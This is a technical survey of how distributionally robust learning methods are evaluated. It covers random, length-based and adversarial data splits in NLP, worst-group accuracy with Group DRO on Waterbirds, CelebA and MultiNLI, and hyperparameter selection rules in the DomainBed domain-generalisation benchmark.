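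A simple way to generate such tests is to resample one test set with different proportions of its classes or groups. If the minority share in the two-group example rises in even steps from 5% to 50%, model A's accuracy falls from 95.2% to 78.5%, and model B's from 92.4% to 86.5%. B's accuracy varies about a third as much and has the higher average, 89.4% against 86.8%. Which model has the higher average depends on the range of shares, but B has the smaller spread over any range. A small spread alone doesn't show that a model is good, since a model that guesses at random between two balanced classes scores about 50% on every resample.

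## Language datasets split at random, by sentence length and adversarially

In a simulation, the researcher can draw test data from any distribution, but with real text, the test data usually come from the same collection as the training data, and the researcher has to decide which part to hold out. Natural language processing researchers have disagreed about this choice since 2019. The main studies on each side compare ordinary systems, not DRO methods, but anyone testing a DRO method on text faces the same decision.

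### Standard splits and random splits

Researchers in the field customarily used a standard split, a single division of a dataset into training and test portions, so everyone reported scores on the same test portion. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, checked whether the resulting rankings depend on that one division. They collected nine part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Each had set a record on the same sections of *Wall Street Journal* text. The six that still ran kept their published order on the standard split, and every difference was statistically significant.

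Gorman and Bedrick then repeated the comparison on 20 random splits, and most of the ranking held. In four of the five pairs of adjacent taggers, the higher-ranked one was significantly better on at least 19 splits. The exception was the Stanford tagger and LAPOS. Stanford had won by 97.35% to 97.22% on the standard split, a difference of about 170 words in 130,000, but it was significantly better on only one random split and scored lower on two. On a re-annotated version of much of the same text, Stanford was never significantly better and scored lower on 14 splits. Gorman and Bedrick concluded that its published advantage was overfitted to the standard split and recommended random splits for comparing systems.

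Scores were also slightly higher on the random splits, probably because they shuffle individual sentences. One article in the standard training portion uses the word "asbestos" 15 times, while the standard test portion contains it once. A random split scatters that article's sentences over both portions, so a tagger can be trained on some sentences containing the word and tested on others. Random splits therefore avoid relying on one arbitrary division, but they make the test easier.

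Szymański and Gorman (2020) later developed the approach into a Bayesian comparison. It uses cross-validation on several datasets to estimate how likely one model is to outperform another. But results from repeatedly reshuffling newspaper articles from one source apply only to that source.

### Seven tasks and five kinds of test data

In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) argued that systems should be compared on the text users would expect them to handle, which an annotated collection may represent badly. They tested this on seven tasks: part-of-speech tagging, headline writing, predicting the quality of translations, predicting emojis, sorting news by topic, and two "probing" tasks. The probing tasks test how much information a language model (BERT) keeps about a sentence, such as which words it contains or whether two neighbouring words have changed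 places.

They used up to five kinds of test data for each task. Besides standard splits, where these existed, and random ones, they made a split by length, in which the longest tenth of the sentences formed the test set. Every test sentence was thus longer than any in training. The fourth kind was an adversarial split, meant to put the test set as far as possible from the training set in Wasserstein distance. Finding the best such split would take far too long on a real dataset, so they approximated it:

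1. Measure how far apart examples are by the Wasserstein distance between them, and store the examples in an index that quickly finds the nearest neighbours of any one.
2. Pick one example at random as the centre of the test set.
3. Move its nearest neighbours from the training data to the test set, one at a time, until the test set is large enough.
4. Train on the remaining examples, score the model on the test set, and start again with a new centre. The result is the average of five runs.

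The test set is then a cluster of similar examples. Suppose a collection has 80 sentences about finance and 20 about sport. A random test set of ten contains about two sport sentences, while a cluster around a sport sentence may contain ten. A cluster from the middle of the finance sentences leaves plenty of similar text for training. Because the centres are random and the results are averaged, calling them "worst case" is an overstatement. The procedure also doesn't use the model's mistakes to choose the test set, so a test set far from the training data may not be hard for the model.

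The fifth kind of test data was new samples, and results on the other kinds should predict results on these. The new samples came from sources similar to those of the training data, often from a later date. For the tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, they were reports from the news agency Xinhua, and for emojis, they were tweets from the day after the training period. Søgaard and colleagues call such samples in-domain, although the later date or different source makes them mildly OOD.

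For most tasks, the score is the share of a simple baseline's errors that the system removes:

$$r=\frac{p_s-p_b}{1-p_b}$$

Here $p_s$ is the system's performance and $p_b$ the baseline's. The baseline guesses at random, except on the headline task, where it copies the article's first sentence. If guessing is right half the time, a score of 0.808 means 90.4% accuracy and 0.450 means 72.5%.

| Task | Standard | Random | Longest sentences | Adversarial | New samples |
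|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Probing: word content | 0.520 | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Probing: swapped words | 0.800 | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Headlines | 0.073 | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Emojis | – | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| News topics | – | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
| Translation quality (prediction error, lower is better) | 0.502 | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |

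Random splits were too optimistic on all seven tasks. The length split was too optimistic on five and the adversarial split on four. Søgaard and colleagues report a mean squared error against the new samples of 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for the length split and 0.011 for the adversarial one. (They also print 0.179 for standard splits, but the rows of the table give about 0.05.)

The advantage of adversarial splits comes largely from the two probing tasks, which account for almost nine tenths of the squared error of random splits. Without them, the error is about 0.005 for random splits, 0.004 for adversarial splits and 0.009 for length splits. On headlines and emojis, the random split estimated performance on new samples more accurately than the adversarial split did. The evidence that random splits overestimate performance is therefore much stronger than the evidence that adversarial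 splits estimate it accurately.

The length split illustrates the first fault of a misspecified test set, which is that it lacks a harmful shift. In emoji prediction and news topic classification, systems scored higher on the longest texts than on random ones, perhaps because longer texts offer more clues. Scores also depend heavily on how a biased split is made. When Søgaard and colleagues held out sentences of randomly chosen lengths instead of the longest ones, scores on the probing tasks were about as high as on the standard split.

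Part of the gap between scores on random splits and scores on new samples comes from the passage of time. Søgaard and colleagues trained one headline-generation model on articles from 1994 to 1998 and another on articles from 1999 to 2003, then tested both on articles from 2004. The model trained on the older articles had only about half the other's lead over a baseline that copies the first sentence. One small cause was that newspapers had increasingly dropped the full stops from "U.S.", while this model kept writing them.

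### When a harder test changes the ranking

Inflated scores don't change a ranking if every system loses the same number of points on new text. Søgaard and colleagues give one example of unequal losses. They compared their tagger with and without its final layer, a conditional random field (CRF), which chooses the best sequence of tags for the whole sentence.

| Tagger | Random splits | New text | Loss |
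|---|---|---|---|
| With CRF layer | 0.962 | 0.927 | 0.035 |
| Without CRF layer | 0.952 | 0.930 | 0.022 |

The version with the layer ranks first on random splits and second on new text, where Søgaard and colleagues report that the difference is significant. The ranking may reverse because the layer learns which tags tend to follow one another in *Wall Street Journal* prose, and these patterns hold less well in Xinhua's reports. But they acknowledge that tagging is also the one task where differences between annotators could explain the results, so the reversal may partly reflect labelling habits. They give no adversarial score for the tagger without the layer, so it is unknown whether the adversarial split would have predicted the reversal.

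Studies of other data found similar changes. *Refnd* and *ReLaG* are tools for splitting data in which many items are related, such as protein fragments from one family. In *Refnd*'s experiments (2026), a small neural network predicted the antimicrobial strength of protein fragments better than a linear model on random splits, with correlations of 0.664 and 0.599. When the split kept close relatives apart, the linear model did slightly better on average, because the network's lead had come from recognising relatives of its training examples. In a synthetic test in *ReLaG* (2026), 98.4% of randomly chosen test fragments had a close relative in the training set, and the correlation fell from 0.86 on the random test set to 0.74 on data meant to represent real use. *Time to Split* (2025), a comparison of recommender systems, found that the ranking of models regularly changed with the splitting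 method, though it stayed stable on two of the datasets.

Evidence also suggests that a harder split can hurt different systems in much the same way. *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard* (Bogin, Gupta and Berant, 2022) trained four language models to translate questions into small programs, then tested them on programs absent from training. Depending on the dataset, all four were right or all four were wrong on 75% to 87% of the test examples, compared with the 16% to 57% expected if their errors had been independent. Difficulty depended mostly on whether the test program contained a combination of neighbouring elements unlike any in the training data. When systems fail on the same examples, making a test harder lowers all their scores and leaves little room for their ranking to change.

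### Nineteen languages with little data

Søgaard and colleagues used mostly English data and, apart from the tagger, one system per task. *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (Liu and Dorr, 2024) compared four models on morphological segmentation, the task of splitting a word into its meaningful parts, as in "avocado" + "s". It covered 19 languages, ten of them indigenous or endangered. The word lists ranged from 595 words for Hupa, a language of northern California, to 10,040 for Zulu.

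They first set aside between 10% and 50% of each list as a "new" sample. They split the rest nine to one into training and evaluation sets, either at random or adversarially, and tested which evaluation set better predicted the results on the new sample. They ran the experiment twice, drawing the new samples at random the first time and adversarially the second. The scores below are for the best model, a CRF used on its own, averaged over the languages. They are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both wrong and missed segments.

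| New sample drawn | Split of the remaining words | Evaluation set | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Random | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| At random | Adversarial | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Adversarially | Random | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Adversarially | Adversarial | 0.67 | 0.59 |

When the new samples were drawn at random, random splits predicted the score almost perfectly and adversarial splits were too pessimistic. This was inevitable, because a random split's evaluation set and the new sample were both random draws from the same list. When the new samples were drawn adversarially, both kinds of split were too optimistic, but adversarial splits were closer, with an average error over the four models of 0.09, against 0.15 for random splits. The two studies agree that random splits overestimate performance when the new data differ from the old.

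Adversarial splits remove a whole cluster of similar words from training, which makes the model do worse on the new sample (0.59 against 0.65 in the last column). A researcher who uses such a split to estimate performance can avoid most of this drop by retraining on all the data before using the model.

Liu and Dorr counted how often the four models ranked in the same order on the evaluation set and the new sample. They treated the two most common orders as one because these differed only in the positions of two models with nearly equal scores.

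| New sample drawn | Matching rankings, random splits | Matching rankings, adversarial splits |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 91.47% | 90.26% |
| Adversarially | 78.67% | 75.79% |

Random splits predicted the models' ranking better in both rows, including the one where adversarial splits predicted the scores better. A split that predicts scores better can therefore predict ranks worse. The differences between splits are small, though. Each percentage summarises about 2,850 combinations of data, and even if these were independent, the 1.2-point gap in the first row would be within the range of chance. The type of new sample mattered far more, lowering the agreement by 13 to 14 points. Neither the split nor the sample type had much effect on which model won, because the CRF ranked first in the most common order for every language.

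### Why the two studies disagree

The papers disagree mostly because they chose different targets. Søgaard and colleagues looked for text from another source or a later date. Liu and Dorr drew new samples from the same word lists because they could find no data from separate domains for these languages. A random split gives a fair estimate of performance on more words from the same list, but a poor estimate of performance on later text, such as next year's headlines.

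The amount of data may matter too. If half of the Hupa list becomes the new sample, fewer than 300 words remain, and the evaluation set has about 30. Removing 30 similar words could remove the model's only examples of some prefix, while losing a cluster would do less harm to a tagger with 38,000 training sentences. But Liu and Dorr's results do not show a simple effect of size. With adversarially drawn new samples, adversarial splitting lowered the CRF's score by 0.02 in Popoluca (898 words), 0.18 in Indonesian (3,500 words) and 0.04 in Zulu. No experiment has varied the amount of data while holding the task and the target fixed, so this explanation is still a guess.

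### What carries over to robust training

Designers of a DRO method hope for unequal losses under a shift. An adversarial split can reveal them only if the distance between its two portions resembles the shift that the method guards against.

Søgaard and colleagues conclude, more strongly, that reweighting the existing data cannot predict the error on new samples. This would be a problem for f-divergence DRO, whose uncertainty set contains only reweightings of the training examples. Their experiment does not establish it, because five random clusters are a small selection of the possible reweightings, some of which raise the error rate to 100%. The practical difficulty is knowing in advance which reweighting resembles the new text.

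Broscheit, Do and Gaspers (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Finetuning BERT for Covariate Drift in Spoken Language Understanding*, tested DRO methods on a split of this kind. They clustered voice-assistant commands, either by what users asked for or by how they phrased it, and moved whole clusters into the test set while keeping the mix of labels nearly unchanged. ERM's score fell by up to 5 points between validation and test. The simplest robust method, which averages only the largest losses in each batch (a form of CVaR), was significantly better than ERM in many of the 16 scenarios and significantly worse in none. Group DRO did poorly, even though it was given the true clusters as its groups.

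That result is weaker evidence against Group DRO than it seems. In half the scenarios, the shifted test clusters were missing from training, so the test set lay outside the method's uncertainty set, which contains only mixtures of the training groups. In the other half, 2% to 3% of the training data came from the test clusters, but Group DRO still did not beat ERM. Broscheit and colleagues suspect overfitting, since some clusters had as few as ten examples. Including data from the test clusters also helped ERM more than it helped most of the robust methods, as did tuning on shifted validation data, and both reduced the number of scenarios in which a robust method won. A split that leaves some test-cluster examples in training can therefore hide a robust method's advantage over ERM.

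### Choosing a split by its purpose

The results of both studies fit the advice in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* to choose a split according to the purpose of the evaluation. (Søgaard co-wrote this review, which covers 257 papers.) A random split suits someone who expects more data of the same kind, provided that closely related examples stay on the same side of the split. Someone who will use a system next year or in another place should hold out the latest data or a whole source, as researchers do with census tables from different years and states.

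Authors rarely have to explain why they chose random or deliberately difficult test examples. The review examines the checklists that two major publishers of this research, the Association for Computational Linguistics and the NeurIPS conference, require with each submission. Both include a question about how authors divided their data, but neither includes one about why they chose that kind of test example. The review's own checklist adds one.

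## Worst-group accuracy on images and text with known groups

When a dataset has group labels, researchers can measure a model's accuracy on its worst group. The model will be at least that accurate on any mixture of the groups, so researchers don't have to guess which split will resemble future data. Sagawa and colleagues based a protocol on this fact, training with Group DRO and scoring by worst-group accuracy, and later work has largely kept it.

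### Three datasets and their groups

Each dataset pairs a label with an attribute that tends to accompany it, and every combination of the two is a group. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the sentences often used words such as "never" or "nothing" in contradictions, so a model can do well by detecting negation.

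| Dataset | Training examples | Groups | Smallest group | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 4 | Waterbirds on land | 56 (1.2%) |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 4 | Blond men | 1,387 (0.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 6 | Implied sentences with a negation | 1,521 (0.7%) |

A test set of 5,794 bird pictures in the training proportions would include only 68 waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues made the pictures themselves, so they could avoid this by splitting each kind of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds in the validation and test sets. To report average accuracy, they weighted the group accuracies by the training proportions, which reconstructs the score on a random split. For CelebA, they kept the official split, which has 180 blond men among its 19,962 test images.

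### Why Group DRO needs regularisation

Group DRO keeps a weight for each group. At each step, it picks a random group and draws an example from it. It then multiplies the group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and updates the model in proportion to the group's new weight. Groups with high losses gradually dominate training.

A large network can defeat this mechanism by memorising the training set. Once every training loss is close to zero, the highest group loss is close to zero too, and ERM's solution is also optimal for Group DRO. What remains is the difference between a group's loss on new data and its loss on the training data,

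$$\delta_g=\mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_g}[\ell]$$

where $\hat P_g$ is the group's training examples. Neither objective contains this gap, and it is largest for small groups.

Sagawa and colleagues tried two ways to prevent memorisation. They increased the penalty on large network weights to as much as 10,000 times its usual strength, or they stopped training early, after one pass through the images or three through the text. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with ERM before the slash and Group DRO after it.

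| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

"Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts" concludes that Group DRO brings no improvement under standard training. That fits CelebA and MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 17 points higher than ERM's. Regularisation made ERM much worse on the two image datasets, because a model that can no longer fit every example loses accuracy on the rarest cases first. With early stopping, Group DRO leads ERM by 79 points on Waterbirds, but it leads the best ERM model in the paper's table by only 26.

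Even with a strong penalty, Group DRO's accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group fell by 15.4 points between training and test, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tuned constant, so that training gives small groups more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

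### How the rankings compare

Sagawa and colleagues also tuned each method separately, which makes the comparison fairer to ERM. They included upweighting, a simpler method that samples equally often from every group. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Dataset and metric | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average | 97.0 (0.2) | 95.1 (0.3) | 93.5 (0.3) |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) |
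| CelebA, average | 94.9 (0.2) | 92.9 (0.2) | 92.9 (0.2) |
| CelebA, worst group | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) |
| MultiNLI, average | 82.8 (0.1) | 81.2 (0.1) | 81.4 (0.1) |
| MultiNLI, worst group | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) |

On all three datasets, Group DRO has 1.4 to 3.5 points lower average accuracy than ERM but 11 to 41 points higher worst-group accuracy, which matches the gain of 10 to 40 points that Sagawa and colleagues report. On Waterbirds, the ranking of all the methods reverses between the two metrics. Upweighting has the lowest average and worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, so balancing the groups does not always help the worst one.

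The test contains exactly the shift that Group DRO guards against, so the rank reversal is good evidence that the method works when the groups are right.

### When group labels are missing

The protocol uses group labels to train the model, to select the stopping point and hyperparameters, and to score the result. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) removed the labels from training and selection. It compared 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, using more than 10,000 trained models.

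When group labels aren't available in training, Group DRO has to treat each class as a group. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was then 73.1%, compared with 69.1% for ERM and the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues got with the true groups. Across all 12 datasets, Group DRO averaged 64.5% and ERM 59.9%. That lead of 4.6 points falls to 2.0 without CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays on which Group DRO scored 74.7% and ERM 41.7%. ERM did better than Group DRO on five of the 12 datasets.

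The highest means, 66.2% and 66.1%, came from two methods that keep a network's learned features and retrain only its final layer on balanced data. Yang and colleagues found consistent gains where the problem was a spurious correlation or unequal class sizes. They found little improvement where some attributes were rare, and none where the test set contained attributes absent from training.

The choice of stopping point can reduce worst-group accuracy more than the choice of method. On six datasets, Yang and colleagues compared selection rules with an oracle that picks the model with the best worst-group accuracy. Selecting on overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the oracle's on average, and 30.9 points below on CheXpert. Selecting on the accuracy of the worst class, which requires no group labels, reduced the average gap to 1.8 points. This rule probably works because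 the worst group often belongs to the worst class, as blond men do in CelebA. It would be less useful if failures were spread evenly over the classes, and even on CelebA the gap was 5.0 points.

Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, found a larger effect in GRACE, a register of heart patients. They tested two methods that use no group labels in training. Just Train Twice (JTT) retrains a model with extra weight on its earlier mistakes, and Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) uses similar weighting but retrains only the final layer. When models were selected using group labels, JTT reached 90.2% accuracy on the worst group and AFR 87.6%. When they were selected by worst-class accuracy, these figures fell to 67.2% and 52.7%. ERM scored 93.3% either way, so neither method was worth using on these data.

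Worst-group accuracy can't be calculated if the test data lack group labels. Without them, a researcher could use only average accuracy, which is highest for ERM on all three of the original datasets.

### When worst-group accuracy rises and precision falls

Worst-group accuracy measures how many members of a group a model classifies correctly, but not how many examples from other classes it wrongly assigns to that group's class. Those errors lower precision, the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. Yang and colleagues plotted worst-group accuracy against other metrics for many models. As it rose, accuracy on a group-balanced test set also rose, but worst-case precision fell.

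This can happen on the CelebA test set, which has 2,480 blond women, 180 blond men and 17,302 people with other hair. If a model recognises 85% of the blond women and 40% of the blond men, and wrongly calls 2% of the others blond, it makes 2,526 "blond" predictions, of which 86% are right. A second model that recognises 92% of the blond women and 88% of the blond men, but calls 7% of the others blond, would have more than twice the worst-group accuracy, but only 67% of its 3,651 "blond" predictions would be right. In a screening test for a disease, the second model would find more of the sick patients in the neglected group but send over three times as many healthy people for follow-up.

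### Accuracy that swings during training

Methods that look for the worst cases without group labels also have unstable worst-group accuracy during training, so the reported score depends heavily on when training stops. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) trained ERM, CVaR and χ²-divergence DRO on CelebA for 30 epochs (passes through the data) and measured test accuracy after each one, using 16 overlapping groups. The standard deviation of worst-group accuracy from epoch to epoch was 8.6 points for ERM, 21.5 for CVaR and 19.1 for χ²-DRO. They chose the stopping point using group labels in the validation set, and found no satisfactory rule that works without them.

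They blame outliers, such as mislabelled examples, which have high losses and so attract the adversary's weight. To check, they removed the 1,000 training examples that ERM fitted worst, a fifth of the total, from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending. Both DRO methods became stable. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, the instability returned, while ERM's results barely changed. The label flips are clearer evidence than the removal, because the removed examples must also have included valid but difficult cases.

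Their remedy, DORO, ignores a small share of the highest-loss examples in each batch and applies DRO to the rest. On CelebA, it cut the standard deviations to 16.8 and 13.0 points and raised CVaR's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 72.2%, compared with 53.9% for ERM. The best results came from training for the worst 10% to 30% of cases, although the smallest group was only 0.8% of the data. Zhai and colleagues guess that about 0.5% of CelebA is noise, in which case mislabelled pictures could make up most of the worst 0.8%. Zhai and colleagues did not test Group DRO, which cannot single out individual examples.

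### A shift inside the minority group

Group DRO assumes that a group's training examples represent the group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) breaks this assumption by changing which members of the smallest group appear in training and testing. In its version of Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are all waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes, in the training set and all seabirds in the test set. In its version of CelebA, blond men never wear glasses in the training set and always do in the test set. The other groups are unchanged.

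They also propose a method for this kind of shift. Like Group DRO, it lets the adversary choose any mixture of the groups, but it also puts a Wasserstein ball around each group, with a larger radius for smaller groups. The balls are defined in the feature space of the network's last hidden layer, so the adversary alters features instead of pixels. The table compares the method's worst-group accuracy with that of Group DRO and three other methods that use group labels. LISA trains on blends of examples, DFR retrains the final layer on balanced data, and PDE starts training on a small balanced set and gradually adds the rest of the data.

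| Method | Waterbirds | Shifted Waterbirds | CelebA | Shifted CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 91.7 | 89.3 | 59.8 |
| LISA | 89.2 | 79.1 | 89.3 | 60.6 |
| DFR | 90.2 | 89.2 | 80.7 | 50.3 |
| PDE | 90.3 | 84.4 | 91.0 | 56.3 |
| Hierarchical DRO | 90.8 | 93.7 | 90.4 | 72.1 |

PDE's worst-group accuracy on CelebA dropped 34.7 points, moving it from first place to fourth. Its average accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, from 92.0% to 91.6%, so average accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. On Waterbirds, the ranking hardly changed, but the gap between the best and worst methods grew from 1.6 points to 14.6.

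The ranking of methods on shifted CelebA is less certain than the general fall in accuracy. PDE's score had a standard deviation of 11.2 points over three training runs, so it can't be distinguished from Group DRO's or LISA's. Jo and colleagues took PDE's original 91.0% from its developers' paper but ran the shifted test themselves, so differences in implementation may explain some of PDE's drop. The hierarchical method's 12-point lead is more convincing, although it had an advantage because it was designed for shifts within groups. For the other four methods, glasses are a shift outside the uncertainty set or the training groups.

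### Groups that nobody listed

A researcher may also leave out a whole group. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that any population divided into groups has at least one group whose omission makes Group DRO either pointless, because ERM already minimises the worst loss over the remaining groups, or potentially harmful, because some Group DRO solution has a higher loss on the omitted group than ERM does.

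With two groups, the argument is short. ERM minimises the weighted sum

$$\pi_1R_1+\pi_2R_2$$

where $\pi_g$ is a group's share of the population and $R_g$ its expected loss. If Group DRO knows only group 1 and finds a model with a lower $R_1$ than ERM's, then $R_2$ must be higher. Otherwise the new model would have a lower sum than ERM, which is impossible. With more groups, an omitted one can benefit from its resemblance to those on the list, and the theorem doesn't claim that every omission does harm.

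In their experiments, Group DRO with an incomplete list of groups had higher worst-group accuracy than ERM, but probably most of the gain came from balancing the classes and the partial group labels added little. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not, they revealed one identity at a time, such as Black or Muslim, and scored the models on all identities. Group DRO reached 62.9% to 66.7% on the worst group, and ERM reached 48.0%. On CheXpert, with only race or gender known, Group DRO reached about 70% and ERM 41.7%. A method that only balances the classes when retraining the final layer scored 61.5% to 63.1% on CivilComments and 71% on CheXpert.

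Group DRO can also improve worst-group accuracy when the groups are wrongly specified. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in the CelebA group definitions with whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes such as glasses and smiling, which made 64 groups instead of four. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% when it used gender and 37.8% for ERM. Lipstick is an easy case, though, because it follows gender closely in these pictures.

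### Wrong labels and small groups

Group DRO's score on Waterbirds rose under the shift, from 90.6% to 91.7%, because of label errors in the original dataset. It labels three landbirds, the western wood-pewee, the eastern towhee and the western meadowlark, as waterbirds, which Jo and colleagues had corrected in their shifted version. When they corrected the original as well, Group DRO's score there rose to 94.1% and the hierarchical method's to 95.1%, so the shift did lower accuracy. The label errors had lowered Group DRO's score by 3.5 points, more than twice the gap between the best and worst of the five methods on the original data.

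Sampling noise can be just as large. On CelebA, Group DRO's 88.9% rests on 180 blond men, so its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.889\times 0.111}{180}}\approx 0.023$$

or 2.3 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 84% to 94%. Jo and colleagues list nine robust methods on the original CelebA, and seven of them score between 88.8% and 91.0%. The whole range amounts to four men. Methods tested on the same pictures do share some of their luck, so the noise in a difference depends on how often two models disagree. If exactly one of two models is right on each of 16 men, the standard error of the difference is still about 2.2 points. The spread over random seeds that papers usually report, 0.4 points for PDE, does not include this noise because every seed uses the same 180 men.

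Taking the minimum over groups also biases the estimate downward. If a model's true accuracy is 90% on each of four groups and the test set has 180 examples of each, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 87.7% on average. With 16 such groups, it will be about 86%. The bias is small when a model performs far worse on one group than on the rest, as ERM models usually do, so measured worst-group accuracy slightly understates the advantage of methods that even out accuracy across groups.

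The noise is worst in model selection. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) argues that earlier evaluations made tuning too easy by including plenty of minority examples in validation. On four of its five image datasets, the study allowed each minority group only 8 training images and 2 validation images. With two images, a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. In 44% of draws, a model with 50% true accuracy on that group will match or beat one with 80%. The study found that model selection and tuning were unreliable with so few minority examples, and that an automatic tool for finding the groups worked poorly with complex features and severe imbalance.

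In Delzer and Bender's comparison, methods based on explaining a network's decisions generally did better than Group DRO and DFR. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which Bender helped develop, was the most consistent. It alters images until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has also changed. The teacher can be a human expert or an unbiased model, so the method uses information that Group DRO does not receive. Delzer and Bender also used Group DRO to repair networks that had already learned the spurious correlation, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used it from the start of training on each task.

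## DomainBed and the choice of hyperparameters on held-out domains

Group DRO can protect a group that occurs in the training data, but a model may later have to handle data from a source that nobody sampled. Researchers in domain generalisation study this harder problem, treating each source of data for a task as a domain. The PACS benchmark, for example, contains images of seven classes, such as dogs and guitars, in four styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches). A model trains on three styles and is tested on the fourth. Each style takes a turn as the test domain, and the score is the average of the four results.

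By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty methods for this task. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that the papers used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing hyperparameters, and that some did not explain how the hyperparameters were chosen. They built DomainBed, a framework that runs every method under the same conditions. Its first version had seven image datasets. Besides PACS, these included Terra Incognita, which has photographs of wild animals taken by cameras at four locations, and DomainNet, which has almost 590,000 images in six styles.

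DomainBed compared ERM with eight specialised methods. Group DRO treats each training domain as a group. Four methods (CORAL, MMD, DANN and C-DANN) train a network to represent all domains similarly. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims to learn features for which the same final classifier is best in every domain. Mixup trains on blends of examples from different domains, and MLDG simulates the shift to a new domain during training.

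### Three rules for choosing hyperparameters

Suppose sketches are the test domain. Under training-domain validation, the researcher holds back a fifth of the photographs, paintings and cartoons, trains on the rest, and keeps the hyperparameters that give the highest accuracy on the held-back images, pooled across the three styles. This is reasonable if sketches are similar enough to the other styles.

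Leave-one-domain-out validation imitates the real task. For each hyperparameter setting, the researcher trains three models, leaving out a different one of the three training styles each time, and scores each model on the style left out. The researcher then trains the final model on all three styles, using the setting with the highest average score. This rule makes sense if the training and test domains are like random draws from one larger population of domains.

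Under test-domain validation, the researcher picks the hyperparameters that work best on a sample of the held-out sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not accept it as a valid benchmark, but they include it to see how much a better choice of hyperparameters could improve results. They allow only 20 evaluations on the test domain, one per hyperparameter setting, and do not let the researcher choose when to stop training.

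Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method should include its rule for choosing hyperparameters. Choosing them is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and it also requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. Each method makes a different assumption, so no single rule obviously suits them all. They call a method published without a rule incomplete because its users have to guess. They would still allow oracle results for such a method, but only if the paper labels them clearly and does not compare them with a baseline tuned without the oracle.

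Papers still differ in how they choose hyperparameters. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses training-domain validation, while *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) uses the test domain.

### Results under each rule

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each combination of method and test domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over the seven datasets.

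| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test domain (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| MLDG | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| C-DANN | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |

No method beats ERM by more than 0.9 points under any selection rule, while changing the rule moves ERM's score by up to 5.1 points. Much of that change comes from one dataset, Colored MNIST, in which a model classifies handwritten digits as low or high. The digits' colour predicts the label in all three domains, but the relation is reversed in one. Holding out one domain for testing and another for validation leaves only one for training, and ERM's accuracy drops to 34.2%, from 52.0% under training-domain validation.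 On the other six datasets, its average drops only from 69.5% to 68.7%.

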